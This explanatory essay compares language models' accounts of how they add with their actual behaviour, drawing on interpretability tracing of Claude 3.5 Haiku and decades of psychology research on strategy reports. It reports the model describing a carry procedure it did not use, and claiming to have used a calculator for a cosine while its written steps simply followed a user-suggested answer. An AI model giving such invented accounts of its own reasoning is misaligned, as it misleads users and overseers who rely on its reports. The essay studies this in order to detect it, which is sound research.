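# Behavioral signatures as checks on language models' arithmetic self-reports

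## How a model describes its own addition

When a user asks a large language model how it reached a sum, the model typically describes the method children learn at school, adding the columns from the right and carrying the 1. A statement about how one reached an answer is called a self-report. Psychologists compare people's self-reports about arithmetic with their response times and mistakes. It is an open question whether the same comparison works for a language model when the observer sees only the questions and the output.

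In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024, for the sum 36+59 in one word. The model wrote 95. When asked to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, 3+5+1, to make 9. This is the usual way to add on paper, but the researchers had also traced how the network arrived at 95, and the process they found looked different from the one the model described.

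### Two paths to 95

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a number of one or several digits. To produce the next token, the network processes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token, which is added to the text before the next run begins. When a model answers an addition problem in one word, it can't write out the carries, so any addition it does happens inside the network.

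The column method is the school procedure. In each column, starting from the right, add the two digits *a* and *b* and the incoming carry *c*, which is 0 for the first column:

*s* = *a* + *b* + *c*

A person adding by column writes down the last digit of each column's sum, *s*, and carries 1 to the next column if *s* is 10 or more, or 0 otherwise. For 36+59, the ones column gives 6+9+0 = 15, so the person writes 5 and carries 1. The tens column then gives 3+5+1 = 9. The ones column has to come first because the tens digit depends on its carry.

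Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths of computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one rough and one exact. They describe both in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to something a person can name. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, a feature for a number ending in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The network then combines the results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

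This method, two-path addition, estimates the size of the sum, computes its last digit exactly, and combines the two. No step corresponds to carrying a 1. The exact path determines the 5 and the estimate determines the 9, and the answer is still correct if the estimate is off by almost five in either direction.

The model's reply was partly true. The exact path does depend on the sum of 6 and 9, and Lindsey and colleagues remark that the model, like many people, has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers. But the reply also described carrying and a separate sum of the tens, which have no counterpart in what they traced.

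The researchers first traced the sum in a bare prompt, "calc: 36+59=", but the model gave its description in a conversation. Because a model could in principle add differently in the two settings, they also traced the conversational version, working back from the 95, and found the same set of input, addition, lookup-table and sum features.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model describes carrying because it learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. In their view, it learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text. It learned to add because training adjusts the network toward whatever produces the right next token, which need not resemble a school procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion piece, offers the same explanation a little more cautiously, as something the mismatch "may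 reflect". That caution seems right, because the researchers traced how the model produced the number 95 but report no comparable tracing of its sentence about carrying. Their account of where that sentence came from is therefore plausible but untested.

A model may still be able to describe some of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the problem (4+17)×2+7. They found the intermediate values 21 and 42 appearing inside the network, in that order, in a form the model could put into words. These values are the results of steps, so a model might be able to report the 21 without having access to how it turned 4 and 17 into 21.

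The 36+59 case is limited evidence because it is one worked example in one model, which Anthropic has since replaced. Lindsey and colleagues report that they built and studied a substitute that approximates the network with more legible parts, which they grouped by hand. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published examples as success cases, which show that a mechanism exists in some contexts but not how widely it operates.

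Two pieces of evidence beyond the single sum 36+59 support the finding. The researchers based their labels for the addition features on plots of the features' activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also intervened on the exact path while the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

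Extending the analysis to many sums is harder. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated system for labeling groups of features, which its developers ran on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Of 1,885 labeled groups, 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the rest named parts of the visible text. The paper treats this as a sign that the labels are too coarse, and it is not evidence that the two paths are absent. But it means that nobody can yet confirm the two-path account automatically across hundreds of sums.

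### Before the answer, after it, or without any working

In the 36+59 exchange the number came first and the account of it came second. That order matters a great deal, and discussions of model honesty often blur it. Three situations need separate names:

- In the answer-only condition, the model gives the result without writing any working first.
- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model produces before its answer.
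- An after-the-fact explanation is an account of the method that the model gives once the answer is already on the page.

Each forward pass can draw on all the text so far, including the model's own. If a model writes "6+9=15, carry 1" before answering, later passes can use the 1 from the text, but the same words written after the answer cannot have helped produce it.

There is some direct evidence that models use what they write. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave two-, four- and six-digit sums to Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers have published its weights and several stages of its training. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning first. On the 291 sums where the fully trained version finished its response to both prompts, reasoning raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage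 points. Two versions from earlier in training showed no significant gain, but the difference between the earliest and final versions was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Dalton then had the model continue from a partly written solution while blocking its attention to chosen lines. Blocking the line that used a carry ("the hundreds place is 2+4+1", say) did not change the corresponding digit of the answer much more often than blocking a random line. Blocking both that line and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, did more damage than blocking a random pair. With only one of the two lines blocked, the model could probably still recover the carry from the other. But blocking both also upset other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry cannot fully explain the damage. Dalton thinks written reasoning is neither straightforwardly necessary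 for the calculation nor merely for show.

A model's written working is sometimes for show. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on two problems that it worked through in writing. For the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator and the tracing found no sign of a real calculation.

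The model described how it added 36+59 only after it had answered 95, in reply to a second question, so the description played no part in producing the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is therefore mistaken to cite the case as chain of thought that leaves out the shortcuts behind the answer, though the description does leave them out. "I carried the 1" can be false when the model gives only the answer, but it might have been at least partly true if the model had written out the columns first.

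A model's report that it carried a 1 may be true and still show little about introspection, because a model that has just written out its columns can get the report by reading its own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Claude models, does not count a description as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output. Such reports can still be checked for accuracy, but the interesting ones concern sums where the model wrote only the answer.

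### Turning a description into a prediction

Tracing features requires access to a network's internal activity, which someone using a commercial model over the internet does not have. That person can still collect the model's answers, its errors, the time it takes and the length of what it writes. Correct answers alone do not show which method the model used, because every sound method gives 95. The useful evidence is a behavioral signature, a measurable pattern in answers, errors, timing or output length that is expected from one procedure but not from another.

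The last clause of that definition is the most important. Suppose a model in the answer-only condition sometimes answers 36+59 with 85. Either method could produce that error. Someone using the column method would write 85 if they forgot the carry, and two-path addition would give 85 if the estimate came out at 88 instead of 92, because 85 is the closest number to 88 that ends in 5. An answer of 105 would be stronger evidence of two-path addition, which yields it when the estimate drifts above 100. Forgetting a carry never gives 105, so the column method would need some other slip, such as taking 3+5 to be 9. Even so, a single wrong answer can't establish which method the model used. Any signature would lie in how often each kind of error occurs over many sums.

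A claimed method implies a pattern, and the researcher looks for that pattern in data that the report did not influence. If the pattern is missing from a large enough set of sums, the report is probably wrong about those sums. If the pattern is there, the data are consistent with the report, but also with every other procedure that predicts the same pattern.

A model's explanation of how it adds can influence the answers used to check that explanation. If a researcher asks for an explanation and then sets more sums in the same conversation, the explanation is part of the text the model draws on for each later answer, and the model may start adding in columns because it has just described doing so. Asking for written working has a similar but more direct effect. A fair test therefore collects its sums in fresh conversations, in the answer-only condition, and the researcher decides which pattern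 to look for before seeing the results.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on their other two problems, and it didn't require looking inside the network. They told the model what answer the user expected, then varied that answer. A model that is really calculating should reach the same result whatever the user suggests. On the square root problem, the model always found that the root of 64 is 8, though with some second-guessing. On the cosine problem, its written steps consistently led to whichever answer the user had proposed, so they cannot have been the independent calculation they appeared to be.

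The evidence for addition is less direct. No published study appears to have asked a model how it did each sum in a long series and then compared each report with signatures gathered separately.

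## How psychologists check reports of arithmetic strategies

Psychologists have compared people's reports with independent behavioral signatures since the 1980s. The method grew out of earlier studies that tried, without using reports, to work out how children add from how long they take.

### Counting up from the larger number

Groen and Parkman (1972) pictured addition as the work of a mental counter, which a person can set once to any starting value and then raise one unit at a time. A child adding 3+6 could start at 0 and count out both numbers, start at 3 and count six more, or start at 6 and count three more. Starting at 6 takes the least work, because the child makes only as many counts as the smaller number. If setting the counter takes a fixed time *k* and each count takes a time *t*, the total time *T* for the sum of *m* and *n* is

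*T* = *k* + *t* × min(*m*, *n*)

where min(*m*, *n*) stands for the smaller of the two numbers. Psychologists call this the min strategy. Its signature is a straight line: time rises by the same amount with every unit of the smaller number, while the size of the larger number makes no difference.

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Counting Models for Performance Data Addition Facts*, had already tried the idea on 30 first graders. Each child saw all 21 sums with a total of 5 or less on three days, and answered by pressing a numbered button. The children made too few mistakes for a systematic analysis, so the researchers used response times, fitting five versions of the counter model to the third day's data. The min strategy fitted best, with an estimated response time of about 3.3 seconds plus 0.7 seconds per count. As far as the researchers could tell, the children's teachers had not taught them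 to add this way.

Groen and Parkman found that the smaller number was the best of the five predictors for both first graders and adults. *A Componential Model for Mental Addition* (Widaman, Geary and colleagues, 1989) gives the slopes as about 400 milliseconds per count for the children and 20 for the adults. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually recall the answer, in a time that doesn't depend on the numbers, and count only when recall fails. If recall fails on 5% of trials and adults then count no faster than first graders, the average slope is 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds. On this account, the adult slope is an average of two methods and describes hardly any single trial, so it doesn't have to mean that adults count fifty numbers a second.

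A good fit also doesn't establish which mechanism children use. Suppes and Groen pointed out that a model in which children scan a memorized table of sums could predict exactly the same times as the min strategy. Widaman and colleagues add a third candidate, in which a person joins two lengths on a mental number line. And the equation assumes that every child solves a given problem the same way, which Suppes and Groen knew might be false.

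### What the average hid

The psychologist Robert Siegler tested that assumption in his 1987 paper *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*. He timed young children on simple additions and asked them how they had found the answers. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports that when he averaged the times over all trials, as earlier researchers had, they rose linearly with the smaller number. From those averages alone, he would have concluded, as earlier researchers did, that children consistently use the min strategy.

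The children's reports suggested otherwise. Between them they described five strategies, and most children reported using at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. (Counting from one and recalling the answer are the other common methods at this age.)

Siegler then sorted the solution times by the strategy the child had reported on each trial. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the data as a whole or in past studies. On trials where they reported any other strategy, it always accounted for less than 40% and was never a good predictor compared with the alternatives.

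This is strong evidence that the reports were informative. If the children had chosen their descriptions at random, every group of trials would have looked like the full set. A six-year-old is also unlikely to have known what pattern the researcher was looking for. A child might have judged from the delay alone ("that took a while, so I must have counted"), but that would mostly separate slow trials from fast ones. It would not obviously make the times fit a line more closely within the trials the child called counting up.

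Average times fitted the min strategy even though children used it on about a third of trials, and Siegler's results on strategy choice suggest one reason. Children recall answers most often when both numbers are small and count from one mainly when both are large, so slower methods become more common as the smaller number grows. In an invented example, recall takes 2 seconds, counting from one takes 7, and nobody uses the min strategy. If children count from one on 20% of trials when the smaller number is 2, on 40% when it is 4 and on 60% when it is 6, and recall the answer on the rest, the average times are 3, 4 and 5 seconds. These times rise in a straight line with the smaller number, as the min strategy predicts, although no child used it.

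Sorting by strategy also helps when measuring the effects of practice. People get faster at a task with practice, usually following a power law in which the gains are steep at first and then level off. Delaney, Reder and colleagues, in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, argue that the law applies to each strategy within a task. If people switch from calculating answers to remembering them, for instance, averaging all their trials together would mix two different curves.

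Siegler's check supports the children's descriptions as a group, but any particular report could still be wrong. The check works best for a strategy with a precise prediction. The 86% is direct evidence for the trials reported as min, whereas a poor fit to the min model on the other trials shows only that the child was probably doing something else.

### Adults, and the effect of asking

For many years psychologists assumed that educated adults remember single-digit sums. Larger sums take longer and produce more errors, which psychologists call the problem-size effect, and the usual explanation was that people meet large sums less often and so recall them more slowly. Adults' reports of how they solved the problems challenged that assumption. LeFevre and colleagues (1996) found that adults reported retrieving the answer from memory on 71% of problems with one-digit numbers, according to *Give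 or Take* (2025). Participants in *Give or Take*'s own study reported retrieval on 63% of additions, counting on 24%, and transforming the problem into an easier one on 10%. If adults calculate more often when the numbers are large, that alone would make large sums slower on average.

Much therefore depends on whether adults describe their own strategies correctly. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, explains why they might. Someone who solves 4+9 as 4+10−1 reaches 14 before 13, and holds the 14 in mind long enough to notice and report it. Direct recall produces no intermediate value, so a report of retrieval may mean little more than that the person noticed no steps.

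The problem-size effect appears even on small sums that people say they recalled. Some psychologists think adults count on these problems, so quickly and automatically that it feels like remembering. Others think memory is slower for larger sums. Asking participants won't settle the disagreement, because both theories predict the same report.

Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) showed that adults' strategy reports are very sensitive to the experimenter's instructions. If the instructions hint that most people count, more people may say they counted. The instructions may have changed only what people said, or they may have changed how people did the arithmetic, in which case the new reports could be as accurate as the old ones. Response times help distinguish these two explanations. They should stay the same if only the reports changed, but if people switched from recall to counting, they should answer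 more slowly, and their response times should rise more steeply with the size of the numbers.

Researchers who study verbal reports, including Robinson (2001) in work on children's subtraction, distinguish veridicality, which is whether a report is accurate, from reactivity, which is whether asking for the report changes the performance. An accurate report can still be reactive. For example, a person who expects to explain every answer might calculate sums they would otherwise have recalled, and then truthfully report that they calculated them.

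Testing for reactivity requires a comparison group that isn't asked to report its strategies. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, gave single-digit multiplication problems to 64 adults and asked half of them to describe their solutions. Everyone worked under two sets of instructions, one stressing speed and the other accuracy. Describing solutions made no difference to the performance of people with average or high arithmetic fluency, but people with low fluency became slower and more accurate. The speed and accuracy instructions also affected the low-fluency group more than the others, but only when they had to describe their solutions.

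This partly answers Kirk and Ashcraft. Asking about strategies is harmless for many adults, so a researcher who tests mostly fluent students could easily miss the problem. The people it affects are probably also the ones who calculate most, so the distortion occurs where strategy reports are most interesting. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* (2015) found that participants' own strategy ratings predicted their performance better than any other measure in the study, but it warns that those participants were relatively high performers.

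The shape of the distribution of response times offers another check on adults' reports. Response times usually bunch around a typical value, with a long tail of slow answers. One common description treats each time as the sum of a draw from a bell curve with mean μ (mu) and a draw from an exponential distribution with mean τ (tau), so the average time is μ + τ. A larger μ shifts the whole distribution, while a larger τ stretches the tail. Metcalfe cites a study by Campbell and Penner-Wilger (2006) that collected adults' reports on every addition. Trials on which people said they had calculated the answer raised the average mainly through τ. These trials contributed disproportionately to the slow tail, as one would expect if people had taken extra steps on them.

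### Children who misdescribe what they did

Jolles (2015), in *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, tested whether 106 children in Dutch primary schools accurately reported how they solved simple multiplication problems. The children described their method after solving each problem. Their reports largely predicted speed, accuracy, kinds of error and choice of strategy as earlier research would suggest, even after Jolles controlled for differences in mathematical and verbal ability. This is evidence that such reports are generally accurate, though some of the earlier research also relied on reports.

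*Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders* (2021), a study of brain activity, makes a cruder comparison. Its researchers expected children to recall the answers to small problems and work out the answers to large ones. The children's reports matched this expectation 88% of the time. However, children said they had recalled the answer on 144 large problems and worked it out on 148 small ones. The researchers excluded these mismatches, which was reasonable for their purpose, but they are the most informative trials for checking reports because problem size and the child's report imply different strategies. If children solved the 144 large problems faster than other large problems, their reports were probably right and the researchers' expectation was wrong.

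Some reports are plainly wrong. Siegler and Eric Jenkins followed four- and five-year-olds who did not yet know the min strategy. They gave each child seven problems a day for about 30 sessions, asked after every problem how the child had solved it, and videotaped the sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered the min strategy. Some realized they had found a new and quicker way to add, but others said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

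Siegler and Stern (1998) found a similar lag when children gave no audible sign of their strategy. They used problems of the form *a* + *b* − *b*, such as 18+24−24, which a child can answer almost instantly by noticing that the last two numbers cancel. Solution times showed that children used this shortcut before they reported it. If a child answers far too quickly to have added and subtracted but describes doing so, the report is false, and only the solution time reveals it. These children described a method they knew well and had used until recently, so they may have been slow to notice the change rather than making things up.

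In both studies, the evidence against the report is unusually clear because the two methods differ greatly in what the child says aloud or how long the answer takes. Recall and fast counting differ much less, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch.

### Errors that outlive the method

Wrong answers can also point to a strategy, but Siegler's work on multiplication shows that different strategies can produce the same kinds of error. Children who don't know 8×4 often add up fours. If they lose count of the fours, they get 28 or 36, and if they make a small slip in the addition, they get something like 33. Children also make these kinds of error when they retrieve an answer from memory, and so do adults under time pressure.

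Siegler's explanation is that every time a child states an answer to a problem, right or wrong, the link between that answer and the problem gets stronger. A child who has worked out 8×4 as 28 several times may later remember 28, even after giving up the procedure that produced it. A researcher who sees 28 therefore can't tell whether the child calculated it or remembered it.

Other errors distinguish better between counting and recall. Metcalfe recorded adults' mistakes on single-digit additions and multiplications. On small additions, 64 of the 192 errors were the product of the two numbers, such as 12 for 3+4. A person counting up from 4 would have to overshoot by five to reach 12, while a person searching memory could easily retrieve the wrong fact about 3 and 4. On large additions, only 3 of 337 errors were products. This might be because adults rely less on memory for large sums, but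 it might also be because they notice when an answer is absurd, such as 72 for 8+9.

### A test that does without reports

The doubts about self-report led Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol (2007) to look for an objective measure. Their operand-recognition test relies on the idea that calculating makes the original numbers harder to remember. A person who works out 28+13 as 28+10+3 has to break up the 13 and briefly hold 38 in mind, so they should then be slower to recognize 13 as one of the original numbers. A person who recalls a sum directly handles no intermediate values and should recognize the numbers quickly.

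In the experiment, participants saw two numbers one after the other and then a third. On some trials they added the first two and judged whether the third was the correct sum. On others they judged whether the third lay between the first two, which required attention to the same numbers but no calculation. On one-third of all trials, another number then appeared, and participants had to say whether it was one of the original pair. After additions, recognition took 1,180 milliseconds for small problems, 1,358 for medium ones and 1,562 for large two-digit ones. After comparisons, it rose only from 1,127 to 1,185 milliseconds. Thevenot and colleagues concluded that recognition time measured how complex the person's method of adding had been.

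Metcalfe and the psychologist Jamie Campbell suspected another cause. People need time to switch tasks, and often more time after a hard one, so a large addition might slow down whatever comes next. Metcalfe and Campbell tested this by repeating the experiment with 24 volunteers and adding a control task. On some trials, participants judged whether the final number was odd or even. That judgment doesn't depend on remembering the problem, so cluttered memory shouldn't affect it.

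Participants still took 162 milliseconds longer to judge whether a number was odd or even after large additions than after large comparisons. The difference for recognition was 390 milliseconds. If switching causes the same delay in both tasks, it explains about two fifths of the recognition effect. The rest may well reflect how people added. In particular, addition slowed recognition of the second number much more (631 milliseconds) than the first (140 milliseconds). This fits the idea that people usually break up the second number, and it is hard to explain by switching.

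Metcalfe then asked whether the test could detect a difference that psychologists already accepted. Adults report more calculation for simple addition than for simple multiplication, so recognition should be slower after addition. In two experiments it was the same after both. Metcalfe took this as a basic failure of the test, which is probably right, given how robust the difference looks elsewhere. But the argument is somewhat circular, because most of the evidence on how adults choose strategies comes from self-reports, which the new test was meant to replace. A disagreement between a report and an objective measure doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

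### Telling people which strategy to use

Comparisons between strategies are biased when people choose which strategy to use on each problem. People tend to recall the answers to easy problems and work out the hard ones, so recall looks fast partly because people use it on easier problems. Siegler and Lemaire (1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method to remove this bias, as *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* explains. In the choice condition, participants solve each problem however they like. In the no-choice conditions, the experimenter tells them to use one strategy on every problem. Because participants use each strategy on the same problems, the researcher can compare the strategies' speed and accuracy fairly.

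An experiment in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* illustrates the no-choice part. Adults solved blocks of 20 additions using an assigned strategy: recalling the answer, decomposition (splitting a number to make the sum easier) or counting. The order of strategies varied at random between participants. They used each strategy under three levels of memory load before moving on to the next, completing nine blocks in about half an hour. Beforehand, they practiced on 20 problems with a free choice of strategy.

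Researchers can check reports by comparing free trials with the instructed trials. If a person takes 900 milliseconds when told to recall an answer and 2,500 when told to count, a free trial that takes 2,400 milliseconds looks suspicious if they describe it as recall. This comparison depends on how well the person followed the instructions, which can be difficult. Someone told to count up to the answer to 2+2 can hardly avoid knowing it already, and someone told to recall 8+7 may not have the answer memorized. So researchers need evidence beyond people's own word that they followed the instructions.

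### The time it takes to carry

Multi-digit sums can require carrying, a step that single-digit sums lack. Comparing small sums with large ones can give a misleading estimate of how long carrying takes. In the recognition experiment by Metcalfe and Campbell, adults spent an average of 5.6 seconds on the two-digit additions and 3.1 seconds on the medium one-digit ones. All eight two-digit pairs, such as 28+13 and 47+16, required a carry, but they also had more digits to read and a second column to add, so the extra 2.5 seconds does not measure carrying alone.

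Widaman and colleagues treated response time as a sum of separate components. They showed 23 undergraduates 800 additions of four types, from two single digits to two double-digit numbers, each with a stated answer to judge true or false. For every problem, they recorded how much of each hypothesized component it involved. For 36+59, one measure is the product of the digits in each column, 6×9 = 54 for the ones and 3×5 = 15 for the tens. Another is whether there is a carry. They then used a regression to estimate how many milliseconds each component contributed, holding the others fixed.

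The column products predicted times best for all four types of problem. Widaman and colleagues show that products should predict addition times if people look up each column's sum in a memorized table. Carrying had its own measurable effect. The estimates stayed stable across the types of problem, which suggests that the students used much the same components throughout. These results are consistent with people adding column by column, recalling each column's sum and taking extra time whenever they carry. However, the experiment did not sort trials by what the students said they were doing, so, given Siegler's results, the averages may combine several methods.

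### What the method relies on

Siegler's way of checking reports depends on four conditions:

- Time has to reflect steps. *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* (2024) makes the assumption explicit: the researcher counts the mental steps that a method needs on each problem and estimates the time per step, with the min strategy as the simplest case. If a person carries out several steps at once, the count no longer predicts the time. Researchers who use the length of a language model's output in place of time need a similar assumption about length.

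- Strategies have to vary between trials. If a child says "I counted up" every single time, there is nothing to sort, and the researcher is back to fitting one model to one average.

- People have to report trial by trial. A general description given at the end ("I mostly count") can't be matched to particular response times. It may still be accurate as a summary. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which adults judged sums true or false, sometimes while doing a second task. Whether they reported their methods after each trial or only at the end of the session, the results were very similar, with fewer people reporting counting and more reporting recall under the extra load.

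- The signature has to be independent of the report. Response times meet this condition if the clock stops before the person starts to explain and the prospect of explaining doesn't alter the performance. Siegler and Jenkins, by contrast, decided which strategy a child had used by combining the video with the child's own statement. That was a sensible way to find the moment of discovery, but a classification that already includes the statement can't also test whether it was true.

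## What different addition procedures predict, and where their predictions coincide

Siegler could check children's reports because an equation predicted how long each sum should take under the min strategy. Most of the ways a language model might add have no such equation. The predictions below are derived here from the definition of each procedure, unless a source is named, and no study appears to have tested them as a set.

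### Five candidate procedures

Models usually describe the column method. To use it in the answer-only condition, a model would have to add the columns from right to left inside the network and then write only the result. It could misadd a column, for example by taking 3+5 to be 9, or lose a carry. A lost carry makes the answer too small by exactly 10, 100 or a higher power of ten, depending on which column the carry should have reached. If each column goes wrong independently with probability *p*, a sum with *n* columns is correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is 98% for two columns and 82% for twenty. Carrying is an extra step, so sums with more carries should also produce more errors.

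One-column lookahead works from the left, in the order the model writes. For each digit of the answer, the model adds the two digits in that column and checks the next column to the right for a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed this as the way three mid-sized models add, and wrote it as a formula. If *t* is the sum of the two digits in the next column, the model picks the carry *c* at random from two values:

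*c* = ⌊*t*/10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + 1)/10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the two values differ only when *t* is 9. Digits that sum to 10 or more always produce a carry, and digits that sum to 8 or less never do. Digits that sum to 9 produce a carry only if they receive one from further right. The procedure doesn't use the digits there, so it has to guess. A simpler version always assumes there is no carry.

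Two-path addition takes the number closest to a rough estimate that has the correct last digit. If the estimate is off by *e*, the answer is off by *e* rounded to the nearest ten, so errors should be multiples of 10, in either direction. It is unclear how the procedure would extend to longer numbers. If it still combines one estimate with one exact digit, the estimate must fall within 5 of the true total for the answer to be correct. That allows an error of about 5% when the total is 95, but only 0.05% when it is 9,500, so errors in the middle digits should soon appear as the numbers get longer.

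A model might also recall the whole sum from a memorized table. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of pairs by 100, so recall should work for short or common sums and fail for long ones. Carrying should make no difference if sums with carries are as familiar as those without. Wrong answers should often be the right answers to similar or better-known problems.

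Finally, the model can add in columns in its written reasoning. The likely errors are the same as for the column method inside the network, but an observer can see which line is wrong and whether the error carries through to the answer. The amount of writing should grow with the number of columns.

| Procedure | Typical errors | Longer numbers | Carries | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column method inside the network | One column misadded, or an answer too small by 10, 100 and so on | Accuracy falls steadily | More carries, more errors | Rises with columns and carries |
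| One-column lookahead | A digit off by 1, just left of a column whose digits sum to 9 | Accuracy falls steadily from three digits up | Direct carries are safe; carries passed on through a 9 are not | The same for every digit |
| Two-path addition | Off by 10 either way, with the last digit right | Accuracy falls sharply unless the estimate becomes more precise | No effect if the estimate's error is random | The same with or without a carry |
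| Memorized table | Answers to similar or more familiar sums | Accuracy collapses | No effect if the sums are equally familiar | Flat, or higher for rare sums |
| Columns in written reasoning | As for the column method, with the slip visible in the text | Accuracy falls steadily | More carries, more errors | Output grows with the columns |

The effort column is the least certain, because it assumes that extra steps affect response time or output length. A network that runs the same layers for every token may carry out more steps for one sum than another without taking any longer.

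The entries also assume that slips are simple and independent, which real slips may not be. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to imitate two models' mistakes in written multiplication. After inspecting those mistakes by hand, the researchers simulated carry errors by adding or omitting carries in columns that sum to 9 or 10. If written carrying does fail mostly in those columns, its errors will look more like those of one-column lookahead than the table suggests.

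### Three ways to get 85

The wrong answer 85 for 36+59 can come from a lost carry or, in two-path addition, from an estimate between 80 and 90. A memorized table could also give 85, since that is the right answer to 36+49, which differs by one digit. One-column lookahead should never give 85, because the ones digits sum to 15, which guarantees a carry.

Other errors, such as 105, separate the candidates better because no lost carry can produce them. Sums without carries are also useful. In 32+51=83 there is no carry to lose, but two-path addition gives 73 if the estimate falls below 78 and 93 if it rises above 88. The column method can reach 73 or 93 only through a different error, such as misadding 3+5.

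A model could answer 85 to 36+59 because it loses carries or because its estimate of the total drifts, so the test has to compare how often the error occurs on different problems. A good comparison is 41+54, which has the same total but no carry. If the model loses carries, it should answer 85 much more often on 36+59. If its estimate drifts, the mistake should be about equally common on both. A researcher would need many such pairs, preferably with numbers that are about equally familiar, so that a memorized table doesn't also produce a difference.

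Counting answers that are too high is a weaker test than it seems, because a model that estimates sums can err mostly on the low side. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case where the estimate for 36+59 was near 92, which is 3 below the true sum. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve around 92 with an invented standard deviation of 4. The model would then answer 85 about 31% of the time and 105 about 2% of the time. A researcher who saw many 85s and hardly any 105s might wrongly conclude that the model was using carries and sometimes losing them.

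Even the matched pair can mislead if the estimate ignores the last digits. Suppose the model adds the tens and then adds 9 for the ones, the average sum of two random digits. Its estimate for 36+59 is 80+9 = 89, so it answers 85, the nearest number ending in 5. Its estimate for 41+54 is 90+9 = 99, so it answers 95, which is correct. A model that dropped carries would give the same two answers. But the model with the crude estimate would answer 10 too low only when the ones digits are large, and it would answer 10 too high only when they are small, as in 32+51, where it would answer 93 instead of 83.

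The size of the ones digits still distinguishes the two explanations. The crude estimate causes low answers only when the ones digits sum to about 15 or more. On 34+57, where they sum to 11, the estimate is again 89 and the answer is 91, which is right. A model that loses carries should answer 81 to 34+57 about as often as it answers 85 to 36+59. An estimate this crude would get about a quarter of two-digit sums wrong, so a capable model is unlikely to use it. But an estimate that gives the last digits too little weight would produce errors in the same direction, but fewer of them.

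All of these tests require the model to make errors, but *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit as perfectly accurate on two-digit sums. If so, researchers would have to use longer numbers, and nobody has established that the model still adds those by two paths.

### Where one-column lookahead fails

With longer numbers, one-column lookahead makes sharper predictions than the other procedures. In 147+255, an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the ones digits sum to 12 and send a carry to the tens. The tens digits sum to 9, so the added carry makes 10 and sends a carry to the hundreds, giving 402. A run of adjacent columns through which a carry passes is called a carry chain. Suppose a model uses one-column lookahead and defaults to no carry when the lookahead is inconclusive. For the hundreds digit, it checks only the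 tens digits, which sum to 9, so it writes 3 instead of 4. For the tens digit, it checks the ones digits, which sum to 12, so it includes the carry and correctly writes 0. Its answer is therefore 302.

The column method could also give 302, by losing the carry into the hundreds, but it could equally well lose the carry into the tens, giving 392. An answer that is 100 too low means the carry into the hundreds was lost, and one that is 10 too low means the carry into the tens was lost. One-column lookahead should produce only the error of 100, while a model that loses carries at random should produce both.

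The rate of these failures follows from the digits. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 (0+9, 1+8 and so on up to 9+0), so a random column sums to 9 in 10% of cases. The other ingredient is how often a column receives a carry. According to *Combinatorics of balanced carries* (2013), two random digits in base *b* produce a carry with probability 1/2 − 1/(2*b*), which is 45% in ordinary base ten. That is the rate for the ones column. Every later column may also receive a carry, and then digits that sum to 9 are enough to send one on, which raises the probability to 55%. If *q* is the long-run share of columns that send a carry, then

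*q* = 0.45 × (1 − *q*) + 0.55 × *q*

and *q* is exactly one half. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) describes such a sequence of carries as a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each carry depends only on whether there was one just before. The share settles quickly, and by the third column it is already 49.95%.

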